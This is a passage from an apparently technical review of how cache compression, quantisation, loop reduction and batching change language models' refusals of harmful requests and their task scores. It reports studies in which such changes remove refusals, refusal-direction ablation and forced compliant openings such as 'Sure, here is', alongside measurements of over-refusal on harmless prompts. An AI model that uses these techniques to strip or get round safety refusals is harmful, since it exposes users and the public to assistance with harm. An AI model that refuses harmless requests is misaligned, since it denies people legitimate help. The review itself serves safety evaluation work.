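
Other models became much more compliant. A 4-bit cache reduced Qwen-2.5-7B's refusals on AdvBench from 99 to 10 per cent, and a 3-bit cache reduced DeepSeek-7B's from 94 to 48 per cent. At 2 bits, all 11 models refused fewer than half of the requests. But perplexity also rose sharply in these cases, so they are weak evidence that compressing the cache can remove refusals without otherwise harming the model.

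Yi-1.5-9B with a 3-bit cache is a better candidate. Its refusal rate fell from 91.9 to 74.6 per cent, while its perplexity rose by only about a quarter. However, low perplexity doesn't guarantee that a model can still do mathematics or follow instructions, and the published task results don't cover this model.

### Refusals kept, legitimate work damaged

The study's only ordinary task benchmark is IFEval, and the published results cover only Qwen-2.5-7B. The refusal column below uses a small set of direct harmful requests, 18 of which the model refused at 16 bits.

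| Cache | Refusals lost | IFEval prompts passed | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | – | 69.5% | 6.5 |
| 8 bits | 0 of 18 | 59.9% | 6.9 |
| 6 bits | 5 of 18 | 16.8% | 1,803 |
| 4 bits | 15 of 18 | 16.6% | 44,985 |

With the cache at 8 bits, the model kept its refusals but became worse at following instructions. On AdvBench it lost only one of 515 refusals, while on IFEval it failed 87 prompts it had previously passed and passed about 35 it had failed. A split this uneven would almost never happen by chance.

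The size of the loss is uncertain, though. When Xu and colleagues reran the unchanged 16-bit model in a separate session, it passed only 63.96 per cent of the prompts. More than half of the apparent 9.6-point loss could therefore come from differences between sessions. Some of the loss is probably real, because Qwen's perplexity rose by about 6 per cent at 8 bits while the other models' barely changed.

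Tests on harmless prompts give stronger evidence that a compressed cache can preserve refusals and still make a model less useful. The table compares 16-bit and 3-bit caches on AdvBench's harmful requests and XSTest's 250 safe prompts.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.1% → 96.3% | 7.6% → 30.4% | 6.4 → 31.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.0% → 98.3% | 16.4% → 20.0% | 7.7 → 11.7 |
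| Mistral-Small-24B | 98.1% → 97.3% | 12.0% → 22.4% | 10.0 → 12.0 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 94.8% → 94.4% | 4.4% → 14.8% | 4.6 → 11.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 98.8% → 98.1% | 3.2% → 7.2% | 3.7 → 13.5 |

After compression, Llama refused 57 more of the 250 harmless prompts, but a company that checked only AdvBench would probably have approved all five models. At 4 bits, however, all five refused about as many harmless prompts as at 16 bits.

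Some of these refusals may be gibberish. Xu and colleagues looked at 16 harmful requests that Llama answered when they rounded only the keys but, according to WildGuard, refused when they rounded the values too. With only the keys rounded, the replies were fluent and averaged 1,137 characters. With both rounded, they averaged 76 characters and were often garbled.

### Two FP8 formats

Operators can choose between two 8-bit floating-point formats for the cache. The e4m3 format uses four bits for the size of a number and three for its digits, while e5m2 uses five and two. Between 1 and 2, e4m3 can represent eight values and e5m2 only four, but e5m2 covers a much wider range.

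Xu and colleagues ran Qwen-2.5-7B in vLLM on 100 AdvBench requests, and it refused 99 of them with a 16-bit cache. Of those 99, it answered 7 with an 8-bit floating-point cache in the e4m3 format and 30 with one in e5m2, so the conditional flip rate for e5m2 was 30.3 per cent. With their simulated 8-bit integer cache, the rate was only 0.2 per cent on the full set.

The paper's shorter conference version calls e5m2 "standard", but according to vLLM's documentation, the plain "fp8" setting selects e4m3. An operator who turns on FP8 without choosing a format should therefore expect a result closer to the 7 flips, at least for this model. Calibration might reduce the number of flips further. vLLM recommends setting the scales with a calibration dataset, and otherwise sets them all to 1.0. Xu and colleagues used standard settings, so they probably didn't calibrate.

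It is unclear how task performance differs between the two formats. Kübler and colleagues found a 0.79-point task loss with an FP8 cache, but they measured it in Llama-3.1-8B, so it can't be combined with the refusal results for Qwen. A company that has tested one format would need to retest both refusals and tasks before switching to the other.

### Finding and repairing the damage

Xu and colleagues argue that the damage to refusals depends on which channels carry them, and describe three types of failure. In some models, refusals depend on channels with small values, and large values elsewhere make the shared scale too coarse for them. In others, refusals depend on the large channels themselves, so giving each channel its own scale helps less. In the third type, refusals depend on many layers, and small errors in each layer add up.

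To diagnose a model, they first quantise one layer at a time and find the layer where this flips the most refusals. They then compare a single shared scale for that layer with a separate scale for each channel, using 20 prompts:

Per-Channel Reduction = 1 − (flip rate with separate scales / flip rate with a shared scale)

The table shows conditional flip rates on AdvBench. For Gemma-2-9B, separate scales removed all the flips, a score of 100 per cent. For Qwen-2.5-7B, they reduced the flip rate from 68.8 to 31.2 per cent, a score of 54.5 per cent. A high score is a reason to use a separate scale for every 64 channels, and a low score is a reason to keep the most sensitive layers at 16 bits.

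| Model and cache | No repair | First two layers at 16 bits | One scale per 64 channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 4 bits | 90.3% | 1.9% | 88.2% |
| Mistral-7B, 4 bits | 15.2% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 2 bits | 92.0% | 79.2% | 2.7% |

The repairs restore refusals with little extra memory or computation. Protecting two layers of Qwen makes the cache only 7 per cent larger, and the whole procedure takes about 35 minutes on one chip. But the results cover only refusals, so they don't show whether the repairs also restore instruction-following.

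Twenty prompts are too few for a precise diagnosis. Finding the sensitive layer takes at least 50, and random sets of 20 gave scores for Mistral anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent. No model scored below 30 per cent, the cutoff for the type where refusals depend on the large channels, so the evidence for that type is indirect. *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, a companion paper by Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, argues that a model's later training, more than its architecture, determines whether refusals depend on a few layers or many.

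A better rounding method can also prevent much of the damage. KIVI, an existing method that gives each key channel its own scale, lowered Qwen's flip rate at 4 bits from 90.3 to 13.8 per cent. Task scores also depend on the method. *BitDecoding-FP4* (2026) introduces a 4-bit cache that scored within 0.5 points of the 16-bit average on two Qwen3 models, while another 4-bit implementation lost up to 8.5 points, with the largest drops on tasks that involve finding information in long texts. The new cache's developers have an interest in a favourable comparison, but the gap is large.

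### Deleting and merging entries

Eviction can remove a large part of the cache before accuracy falls. *Understanding the Physics of Key-Value Cache Compression for LLMs through Attention Dynamics* (Ananthanarayanan, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2026) tested Llama and Qwen models on artificial passages designed to have little repetition. Accuracy largely held under moderate compression, but invented answers rose sharply once about 90 per cent of the cache had been removed. The rise coincided with every attention head losing the tokens that contained the answer.

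An average score can hide which instructions the model has stopped following. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) found that some instructions fail sooner than others as compression increases, partly because eviction methods delete more of their tokens. A system prompt often contains both safety rules and task instructions, so a model could stop following one and still follow the other.

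*When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold* (2026) is one of the few studies designed to test refusals and tasks under the same eviction. It gave Qwen2.5-3B safety instructions, then 2,048 tokens of filler, then either a harmful request or an MMLU question. The eviction kept only the first four tokens and the last 30 per cent, so it deleted nearly all the safety instructions but left the final request or question intact. Keyword counts of refusals fell but classifier counts held steady, which suggests that the model still declined but in different words. This is a lenient test of task performance, because an MMLU question doesn't depend on the deleted text.

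Protecting refusals can also harm task performance. *AnchorKV* (2026) found that heavy cache eviction weakens safety, and proposed favouring tokens associated with refusal when choosing which to keep. Favouring them too strongly displaced the main content of the prompt and made the model's behaviour less safe again.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Efficiency Meets Safety*, tested cache compression on four models of about 7 billion parameters, using 50 harmful requests and several kinds of jailbreak. Merging produced the worst result. In one test, it raised the share of harmful requests that Llama-2 fulfilled from 0 to 34 per cent, while eviction and quantisation left the model's refusals intact. Merging also ruined Llama-2's performance on long documents, even with a cache twice as large. The model's score on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages, fell from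 31.25 to 2.00.

Ma and colleagues then limited how often each attention head could merge entries. This restored all of Llama-2's refusals in that test but raised its HotpotQA score only to 26.23, still 5 points below the baseline. An operator who checked only refusals would have missed the remaining loss in task performance.

Many of the jailbreaks worked less often after compression, which Ma and colleagues call "accidental robustness". One cause they propose is that eviction deletes the harmful request, so the model can no longer act on it. This prevents harm in that case, but eviction could delete an ordinary request in the same way, so it is hardly a sign that the model has become better at recognising harmful requests.

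### Faithfulness to supplied documents

Many services give a model documents to answer from, and some store the cache for those documents in advance. The model can give a correct answer that the documents don't support, perhaps because it learned the fact in training. In *Faithfulness Is Not Free*, Asad, Bilal and colleagues (2026) tested whether compressing the stored cache makes such answers more common. They gave Qwen2.5-7B one, three or five passages for each of 300 questions from RGB and 300 from HotpotQA, and had a second model judge whether the passages supported each answer.

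An 8-bit cache had almost no effect. A 4-bit cache made answers less accurate, contrary to reports that it reduces only their faithfulness. On RGB, 133 of 900 answers went from right to wrong and 10 went from wrong to right, a net loss of about 14 percentage points. On HotpotQA, 117 of 900 went from right to wrong and 24 went from wrong to right, a net loss of about 10 points.

Faithfulness also fell among answers whose accuracy stayed the same. On RGB, 231 of these answers became less faithful and 24 became more faithful, compared with 173 and 31 on HotpotQA. Asad and colleagues describe these answers as remaining correct, but their method also includes answers that were wrong both times. Their p-values are also too small, because each question appears up to three times. The RGB result is still convincing, since the losses outnumber the gains by almost ten to one and the judge agreed with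 human labels 92 per cent of the time, compared with only 76 per cent on HotpotQA.

The model also responded less often that it couldn't answer. With one HotpotQA passage, the rate fell from 51.3 per cent of questions with the 16-bit cache to 31.7 per cent with the 4-bit one. These questions usually need at least two passages, so declining was often the right response. Answering more of them raised the accuracy score on this part of the test, because some of the guesses were correct.

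## Why do refusals and task performance come apart?

Four explanations fit at least some of the cases where a serving change affected refusals and task performance differently:

- Small errors mostly change answers that were nearly tied, and some tests contain many more near-ties than others.
- A model largely decides whether to refuse in its first few tokens, whereas a long task can go wrong at any step.
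- Refusal depends on a small part of the model's internal state, whereas tasks draw on much more of it.
- Some tests are so easy that a model can get worse without losing any points.

All four could be true at once.

### Nearly tied answers

Quantisation usually flips answers in which the original model had low confidence. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) measured this in a decision model called Clef-flash. The original model's top answer had a probability below 0.7 on 16.3 per cent of the questions, and those questions accounted for every flip in one 8-bit copy and for 86 and 90 per cent of the flips in two 4-bit copies.

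A model's lead on a test item is the gap between its scores for the winning answer and the competing one, and tests differ greatly in how many of their items have small leads. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, the lead was below one on 4 per cent of items from the models' own family of tasks and on 59 per cent of items from public test sets, where the same compression changed more decisions. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) also links the number of changed decisions to how common near-ties are.

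A serving change could therefore preserve refusals of plain harmful requests, because the model strongly favors refusing them, and still change many answers to hard mathematics problems. It could also break refusals of jailbreaks while leaving answers to easy exam questions unchanged. Kaya cites a finding by Razan and Shivam (2026) that the refusals that break are those the model holds most weakly at full precision.

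Near-ties explain why answers flip, but flips in opposite directions can cancel. In *The Vulnerability Window* (2026), simple 4-bit rounding changed 6.37 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's decisions when it acted as a judge, and its accuracy rose by 0.07 points. For a rate to change, something has to push more answers one way than the other. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) propose a formula that shows how this could happen:

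new lead ≈ c × old lead + b

A request's lead is the score for refusing minus the score for complying, so the model complies when the lead is negative. A serving change turns a lead of L into about cL + b. Quantisation usually makes c a little less than 1, which shrinks every lead but can't reverse one. The offset b moves every lead in the same direction. If c is 0.9 and b is −0.5, the model starts complying with requests it had refused with a lead below about 0.56, and no request flips from complying to refusing. Random error around the formula's predictions adds flips in both directions. *Sirius-Tiamat* fitted the formula to its own small models and predicted the flip rate on new items to within 1.3 points.

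If b is large for refusals and close to zero for mathematics, refusals will shift while mathematics scores stay about the same. But the formula does not determine how large b will be for a particular copy.

### Kaya's test of three small models

Kaya compared Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B with quantised copies of themselves, using the same prompts for each pair. Kaya wrote down the main tests and decision rules before collecting the data, although in a private record and not a public registry. There were two settings:

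- **Free start:** the model received one of 400 jailbreak prompts and wrote its own reply.
- **Forced start:** the model received one of 562 harmful requests, and Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply for it to continue.

The 8-bit copies show that a single changed label means little. In the forced start, most of the 8-bit copies' replies were worded differently, and the judging model's label changed on 9.6, 10.1 and 3.0 per cent of prompts. But the overall rate of harmful replies moved by no more than 1.2 percentage points in any model, which is within chance. Rerunning two of the 16-bit models gave identical text every time, so the rounding caused these changes.

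At 4 bits, two models shifted in opposite directions. Llama's rate of complying with jailbreaks fell by 10.3 percentage points in the free start. It stopped complying with 54 prompts and started complying with 13, a split that would almost never occur by chance. The same copy also refused more harmless requests written like jailbreaks, so it had not become better at recognising harm.

When Qwen2.5-3B's replies were forced to begin compliantly, the share that were harmful rose from 18.0 to 24.2 per cent. By Kaya's own labels, the rise was 19.4 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 6 to 33. Without forced tokens, the copy was no more compliant with jailbreaks, and its rate of harmful replies to plain harmful requests rose only from 1.6 to 4.3 per cent, so most of the effect depended on a compliant beginning. Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift in either setting.

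To test whether any error of the same size would have had this effect, Kaya made versions with the rounding error reversed, halved or doubled, and six more with random errors of the original size. Three of the six used the real errors, shuffled within small groups of weights, and the other three used random noise. The table gives the change in harmful or compliant replies, in percentage points.

| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
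|---|---|---|
| Reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Full (the 4-bit copy) | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Double | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Six random errors, average | +0.4 | −1.1 |

The effect grows roughly in proportion to the real error, which is good evidence that the particular pattern of rounding causes the shift. The averages are near zero, but individual versions vary. For Llama, the three shuffled versions shifted by −7.3, −1.0 and −6.0 points, about half the real effect on average, while the three noise versions shifted by +6.5, +0.3 and +0.8. Part of Llama's shift may therefore come from something that shuffling preserves, such as the size of the errors in each group of weights, but three versions of each kind are too few to tell.

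The results also depended on the quantisation method. AWQ reproduced Qwen2.5-3B's shift but not Llama's, and llama.cpp's Q4_K_M format shifted neither model. This probably explains much of the disagreement between studies of refusal in 4-bit models, since each study tests specific quantised copies with their own errors.

The experiment included no task benchmark, so it can't show that task performance held while refusals shifted. Llama with half the rounding error gave each token of the original's replies to harmless prompts only about 0.5 per cent less probability on average, yet its jailbreak compliance rate was 5.8 percentage points lower. MXFP4, another 4-bit format, reduced this probability the most but left Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start behaviour almost unchanged. However, in 10.5 per cent of its replies to 200 harmless prompts, the MXFP4 copy of Qwen2.5-3B went on to write a made-up next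 message from the user, which a test of harmful requests alone could easily miss.

### The first few tokens

Safety training mainly affects how a reply begins. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) summarises a finding by Xiangyu Qi and others (2025) that starting a model's reply with a few words that aren't a refusal can stop it from refusing. A mathematics solution, by contrast, can go wrong hundreds of tokens into the reply.

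If each step has a 0.1 per cent chance of a fatal error and a serving change doubles it, the chance of completing 300 steps correctly falls from 74 to 55 per cent, but the chance of completing five falls only from 99.5 to 99.0 per cent. This is consistent with the results for the 4-bit copies of Llama-3.1-8B that solved up to a third fewer MATH-500 problems but still refused plain misuse requests and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

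Kaya's tests with forced openings give this explanation mixed support. Llama's drop in compliance disappeared when Kaya made its replies to the same jailbreaks begin with "Sure, here is", which suggests that quantisation had changed how the model opened its replies. But Qwen2.5-3B shifted mainly when its replies were forced to open compliantly, so the change must have affected whether it went back to refusing later in the reply.

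Errors in a long task also matter less if the model can recover from them. Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, tested Gemma-4-31B as an agent that uses software tools to handle simulated telecoms support conversations. Switching to a 4-bit copy raised the share of tool calls naming a tool the agent didn't have from 19.5 to 38.3 per cent, but lowered the share of conversations it resolved only from 66.7 to 65.4 per cent. The benchmark allows ten failed calls per conversation, and the agent usually corrected itself.

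Jang and colleagues then counted only the successes with at most two failed calls, and the gap between the two versions grew from 1.3 to 16.7 points. They calculated this from existing logs, so an agent working under a real limit might behave differently. Only one other of the ten combinations of model and task had a significant rise in errors, and that rise was much smaller. They didn't test refusals. Still, the result suggests length alone doesn't make a task fragile. A single wrong step does more harm in a solution the model writes in one pass than in a conversation where it sees an error message and tries again.

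### The refusal direction

Refusal may also depend on a much smaller part of the model than most tasks do. At each layer, a model represents a token as a list of numbers, typically a few thousand long. Andy Arditi and others (2024) averaged these lists over harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is the refusal direction. If r is this direction scaled to length 1, one can remove it from a list x by computing:

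x − (x · r)r

Removing the refusal direction makes many models comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes them refuse harmless ones. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), removing it left the probability of the correct letter on multiple-choice questions essentially unchanged. Damage confined to this direction could therefore remove refusals without lowering exam scores, and damage elsewhere could lower exam scores without removing refusals. But the direction doesn't account for every refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three models with it removed still declined about 30 to 50 per cent of the requests in categories unrelated to safety.

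Quantisation barely changes the refusal direction. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) compares directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In 8-bit copies of two Llama models, the similarity to the original direction was 0.99 to 0.996. When half the weights were removed instead, it fell to between 0.34 and 0.90. Chhabra and Khalili conclude that this explains why quantised models stay safer, but they give no refusal rates for the quantised copies.

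Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, objects that such a number means little without knowing how precisely the researchers estimated the direction. Two estimates from separate halves of the same prompts, in the same model, should have a similarity of about:

1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ²/d

Here n is the number of prompts of each kind, d is the length of the list, and ρ is the distance between the two averages relative to the spread within each group. Chhabra and Khalili report using 128 training prompts of each kind, although Varshney says they did not report n. If Llama-2-7B separates harmful from harmless requests about as well as the model Varshney measured, the formula gives 0.97 to 0.99. Chhabra and Khalili's 0.996 is above that range, which is reasonable evidence that the direction was preserved at 8 bits.

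The direction does move slightly at 4 bits. In Varshney's simulated copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B, its similarity to the original direction was 0.965, while directions computed from two halves of the prompts within the copy had a similarity of 0.980. The gap is about three times the typical variation between such splits. But a similarity of 0.965 is a turn of only about 15 degrees, which seems too small to remove most of a model's refusals.

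Kadadekar found a similarity above 0.97 in every AWQ and GPTQ copy, including those whose refusal rates fell by more than 60 points. The similarity was no lower in those copies than in the others, and uncertainty about the first token didn't distinguish them either. One possible reason is that the reported losses came partly from a change of serving software, in which case the direction could still be intact in the weights. Another is that similarity measures where the direction points, not how far along it each request lies.

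Compressing a prompt can stop a harmful request from activating a model's refusal direction, even though the direction is still there. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) found this with a method called ICAE, which replaces prompts with a compressed form. After compression, harmful requests that the models had refused no longer strongly activated the direction, and the models processed them much like requests they would answer.

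Kaya measured the same quantity in quantised models, and it predicted behaviour poorly. The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B moved 0.80 units away from refusal in the forced start and became more harmful there. It moved further in the free start, by 1.42 units, but did not become more harmful. Across 15 versions of the model, this movement did not correlate significantly with compliance. Across 14 versions of Llama the correlation was moderate, but the version whose compliance fell the most moved away from refusal instead of towards it.

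A model can also get worse at recognising danger without giving more harmful replies. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) examined which words six models were closest to producing just before they began to reply. It scored how well words about danger and refusal separated harmful prompts from harmless lookalikes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At 8 bits the score changed by at most 0.011. In a 4-bit Qwen3-1.7B it fell from 0.895 to about 0.854, yet the share of harmful replies went from 20.4 to 18.8 per cent. These internal measures help explain how refusal works, but none is yet accurate enough to replace testing what the model writes.

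### Running a model with fewer loops

Recognition, refusal and task performance fall at different rates most clearly in recurrent-depth models, which pass their internal state through the same block of weights several times. An operator can save computation by running fewer of these passes, called loops, without changing any weights. Azizi and colleagues ran Ouro-1.4B-Thinking with two loops instead of its usual four. Its score on 120 GSM8K problems fell from 77.5 to 69.2 per cent, while the share of harmful requests it helped with rose from 3.8 to 20.5 per cent.

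The table shows each measure with one loop as a percentage of its value with four loops. Harm detection measures how well a simple classifier can identify harmful requests from the model's internal state. The refusal gap is the share of harmful requests refused minus the share of harmless ones refused.

| Model | Harm detection | GSM8K | Refusal gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 96.1 | 39.8 | 16.1 |
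| Ouro-1.4B | 95.4 | 55.3 | 35.9 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 98.5 | 64.6 | 55.5 |

Harm detection clearly survived better than refusal in all three models. Refusal also fell further than mathematics in all three, but the difference was larger than chance would explain only for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking. That model's results also rest on few replies, because Azizi and colleagues excluded incoherent ones, leaving only 98 of 260 replies to harmful requests.

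In ordinary models, by contrast, reducing computation damaged task performance before refusal. With two of its 28 layers removed, Qwen3-1.7B kept 89.4 per cent of its refusal gap but only 62.5 per cent of its GSM8K score, and Qwen2.5-1.5B showed a similar pattern with one layer removed.

Removing the refusal direction at full depth cut Ouro-1.4B's refusals of harmful requests from 95 to 13 per cent, but Ouro-2.6B-Thinking's only from 95 to 89 per cent. After one loop, the direction in Ouro-1.4B had a similarity of just 0.41 to its final form. By then, the model seems to have detected the harm but not yet turned this into a refusal.

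How well refusals survive a serving change can also depend on how developers trained them, even between models that do similarly well on a task. Azizi and colleagues gave two versions of Ouro-1.4B extra refusal training, one always at the last loop and the other at a randomly chosen loop. When run with one loop, both refused about 98 per cent of harmful requests, but the last-loop version also refused 86.5 per cent of harmless ones, compared with 58.5 per cent for the random-loop version. Their GSM8K scores were almost the same, at 31.7 and 30.0 per cent.

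### Tests that are too easy

Some apparent differences between refusals and task performance come from how they are tested. If a model refuses every request in a test set, the set will reveal damage only when the damage is large enough to turn a confident refusal into compliance. Suppose the logit for a refusing token is 8 higher than the logit for the best compliant token, and a serving change cuts that lead to 4. If these are the only two options, the probability of refusing falls from 99.97 to 98.2 per cent, and the model still refuses every time under greedy decoding.

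Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 152 (v1, local pilot)* probably ran into this ceiling. It compared a 16-bit attention cache with an FP8 one in Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, varying the batch size, prefix caching and amount of random sampling. On three sets of harmful prompts, the models refused with both caches in all 5,386 pairs of replies. On XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, 23 of 1,624 pairs differed, all from the Qwen models. The FP8 cache did worse in 17 of them and better in 6, mostly because a model refused a harmless prompt with one cache but not the other.

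A 17 to 6 split would be mildly significant if the pairs were independent, but the same prompts recur in up to six settings, so the evidence for more over-refusal is weaker than that. The perfect refusal record is also a little suspicious. Kaya found that Llama-3.2-3B complied with 6.4 per cent of plain harmful requests at 16 bits, though with different prompts and a different judge. The labels from Chimeraforge's two judging models agreed well beyond chance on each harmful set, which would be impossible if both models had given every reply the same label. The final scores must therefore have merged some of the different labels.

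Even if the result holds, it covers only requests that these models refuse easily. A more sensitive refusal test would include prompts that the baseline sometimes answers, such as Kaya's jailbreaks. Llama complied with those 45 per cent of the time, so a change in either direction was easy to see.

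## Do batching, new hardware and new serving software move refusals and tasks alike?

Batching rarely changes a small model's refusals or its answers to exam questions, and it seems to change both about equally often. New serving software can have a much larger effect, mainly through its default settings. In one serving program, a model scored 10 points lower on mathematics than in others but resisted jailbreaks about as well. Changing the type of chip hardly affects task scores, but the main chip comparisons did not test refusals of harmful requests.

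### The first test of batching

Batching lets operators serve far more requests on the same hardware. On a laptop graphics chip, Llama-3.2-1B handled 47.5 requests per second in batches of 32, compared with 1.8 one at a time. Kadadekar combined four studies of whether a model that refuses a request sent alone also refuses it in a batch. All four used greedy decoding.

In the first study, Kadadekar gave Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B the same prompts in batches of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and compared every label with the one from a batch of 1. Safety labels flipped in 0.51 per cent of cases, and capability labels, which came from exam questions, flipped in 0.14 per cent. Kadadekar also submitted each batch as a single list of prompts instead of as separate simultaneous requests. The two methods agreed on 99.4 per cent of cases, so the timing of the requests probably did not cause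 the flips.

Batching appeared to change safety behaviour more than three times as often as task answers, but much of the gap probably came from the scoring. For exam questions, the scoring program read only the letter of the chosen option, so rewording rarely affected the mark. It identified refusals by their phrasing, so it could score a reworded refusal as compliance. *Technical Report 138 v2* (2026), a fuller account of this study, reports that the program missed refusals that spelled "can't" with a curly apostrophe. Correcting this error removed all five flips on AdvBench's harmful requests.

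Kadadekar reviewed 63 apparent flips by hand and judged only 17 to be real, which implies a rate of about 0.16 per cent, close to the rate for exam questions. But no second person checked these judgements, and the review covered only cases where the label had changed, so it couldn't find changes that the program had missed.

The "safety" prompts also included much more than harmful requests. *Technical Report 138 v2* describes a smaller rerun with 187 prompts per model, in which safety labels flipped four times as often as capability labels. The counts below are calculated from its published rates.

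| Prompts | What they test | Counted as | Comparisons | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Refusal of plain harmful requests | Safety | 390 | 0 |
| Jailbreaks | Refusal of disguised harmful requests | Safety | 435 | 5 |
| BBQ | Social bias | Safety | 390 | 10 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common false beliefs | Safety | 390 | 12 |
| MMLU | Exam knowledge | Capability | 600 | 5 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | Capability | 600 | 0 |

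Only 5 of the 27 safety flips involved a harmful request. Refusal labels flipped in 5 of 825 comparisons (0.6 per cent) and exam answers in 5 of 1,200 (0.4 per cent), a difference that chance could easily produce. The fourfold gap between safety and capability flips depends almost entirely on whether TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, counts as a safety test. If it counts as a capability test, as it does in the appendix to Kadadekar's paper, the flip rates are 1.2 per cent for safety and 1.1 per cent for capability.

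The rerun did not independently confirm the original gap either. It used the same three models, and the researchers picked prompts that were close calls or had already flipped in the first test. A prompt that flipped once is likely to flip again under the same conditions.

Batching hardly affected how often these models complied with harmful prompts, whatever the exact flip rate. In the original test, they complied with 36.5 per cent of the prompts in batches of 1 and 36.8 per cent in larger batches.

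### Fifteen models

The second study extended the test to many more models, on a different chip. Banterhearts Research Lab's *Technical Report 141* (2026) gives the results in stages:

| Models | Safety labels flipped | Capability labels flipped | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, 3 models | 0.51% | 0.14% | 3.7 |
| Second study, first 7 models | 0.63% | 0.47% | 1.36 |
| Second study, 8 more models | 0.85% | 1.09% | 0.78 |
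| Second study, all 15 models | 0.75% | 0.80% | 0.94 |

The original gap shrank and then reversed, partly because models differ a lot in how easily batching affects them. The share of safety labels that flipped ranged from zero for TinyLlama-1.1B to 2.39 per cent for Phi-2, so the ratio for any three models depends heavily on which three they are. The first study also had few flips, so scoring errors on a handful of prompts could change its ratio considerably.

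The direction of the safety flips also reversed, from mostly unsafe in the first study to mostly safe across the 15 models, where 159 flips went from compliance to refusal and 81 went the other way. Banterhearts Research Lab gives a p-value of one in a million for this split, which is too small because each prompt appears at five batch sizes and can flip more than once. Still, the split is hard to reconcile with the idea that batching generally weakens refusals. But it doesn't show that batching makes models safer, because none of the six prompt sets tests over-refusal.

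How often batching changed a model's text predicted how many of its safety labels flipped, with a correlation of 0.91. Some correlation is inevitable, because a reply that stays the same can't change its label. But comparing two sets of replies for identical text is still a sensible first check, because it takes little compute and needs no judging model. Neither the model's usual refusal rate nor the way developers had trained it to follow instructions predicted the number of flips.

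These flip rates also limit how much batching can have changed the overall scores, because a score can't change by more than the share of answers that flipped. Even if all of Phi-2's flips had been from safe to unsafe, its safety score would have fallen by only 2.39 points on these prompts.

The rates for safety and capability are nearly equal only for the kinds of task tested. MMLU and ARC answers are single letters, whereas GSM8K problems take several steps to solve. In Xin and colleagues' test of server load, 2.5 per cent of final answers on GSM8K changed, about three times the capability rate here. If refusals flip at the rate Kadadekar reports, batching may well change answers on long tasks more often than it changes refusals. But the changes on long tasks mostly cancel out in the overall score. When Pape and colleagues processed GSM8K problems four at a time instead of singly, the scores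 of two models in four serving programs changed by at most about half a point.

Most of these models have between 1 and 4 billion parameters. Banterhearts Research Lab also tested three models of 7 to 15 billion, but the 15-model figures exclude them. The second study used only pattern matching for scoring, so some of the safety flips are probably reworded refusals, as they were in the first. That would make the true rate for refusals lower than 0.75 per cent.

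### Other people's requests

On a shared server, a harmless question may run in the same batch as someone else's jailbreak, so a company might reasonably want to check that other requests in a batch don't affect its model's refusals.

Kadadekar's third study tested this with the three small models from the first, using five kinds of batch and 14,250 records. It found no overall effect of the other requests in a batch, but it could reliably detect only changes of at least 4.7 percentage points. It could easily have missed a 2-point drop in refusals, which many companies would care about.

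*Technical Report 143*, the full account of this study, confirms that requests shared a batch in only 2,466 of 11,151 observations, or 22.1 per cent. If all the other requests ran separately, the study could reliably detect an effect on the batched requests only if it was at least about 21 points (4.7 divided by 0.221). This is a worst case, because the true share of batched requests is probably higher.

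Only 31 flips occurred, 28 of them in the unsafe direction, but they come from three kinds of batch that probably share the same prompts and baseline replies, so one unusual baseline reply could count three times. The scoring is also uncertain. An appendix to Kadadekar's paper says that a judging model labelled the replies, but the paper's limitations section and *Technical Report 143* both say that the labels came from pattern matching, which had produced most of the false flips in the first study.

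A smaller test in *Technical Report 138 v2* makes it seem less likely that the content of other users' requests has an effect. Llama-3.2-1B had an average safety score of 0.537 when it processed prompts alone, and 0.528 whether the rest of the batch was harmless prompts, jailbreaks or other safety prompts. The other two models' scores differed by at most 2 points between any two conditions. These results would be expected if other requests affect scores only by changing the order in which the chip adds numbers.

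### Removing the flips

The fourth study tested whether batching itself had caused the flips. Kadadekar took 55 cases from the first study whose labels had flipped and reran them on an H100 chip, with and without vLLM's batch-invariant kernels. With ordinary kernels, 22 labels flipped and the text changed in 25 cases. With batch-invariant kernels, no labels or text changed.

This is strong evidence that vLLM's batch processing caused those 22 flips, because the prompts, models and chip were the same in both runs. All 22 were on safety prompts, but that isn't evidence that refusals are especially fragile, because the cases came from a study whose flips were mostly on safety prompts.

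The other 33 cases did not flip on the H100 even with ordinary kernels. The original study used a laptop chip, so a prompt that is unstable on one machine may be stable on another. A company therefore can't keep using the same list of sensitive prompts after it changes hardware or software.

### The same model in different serving software

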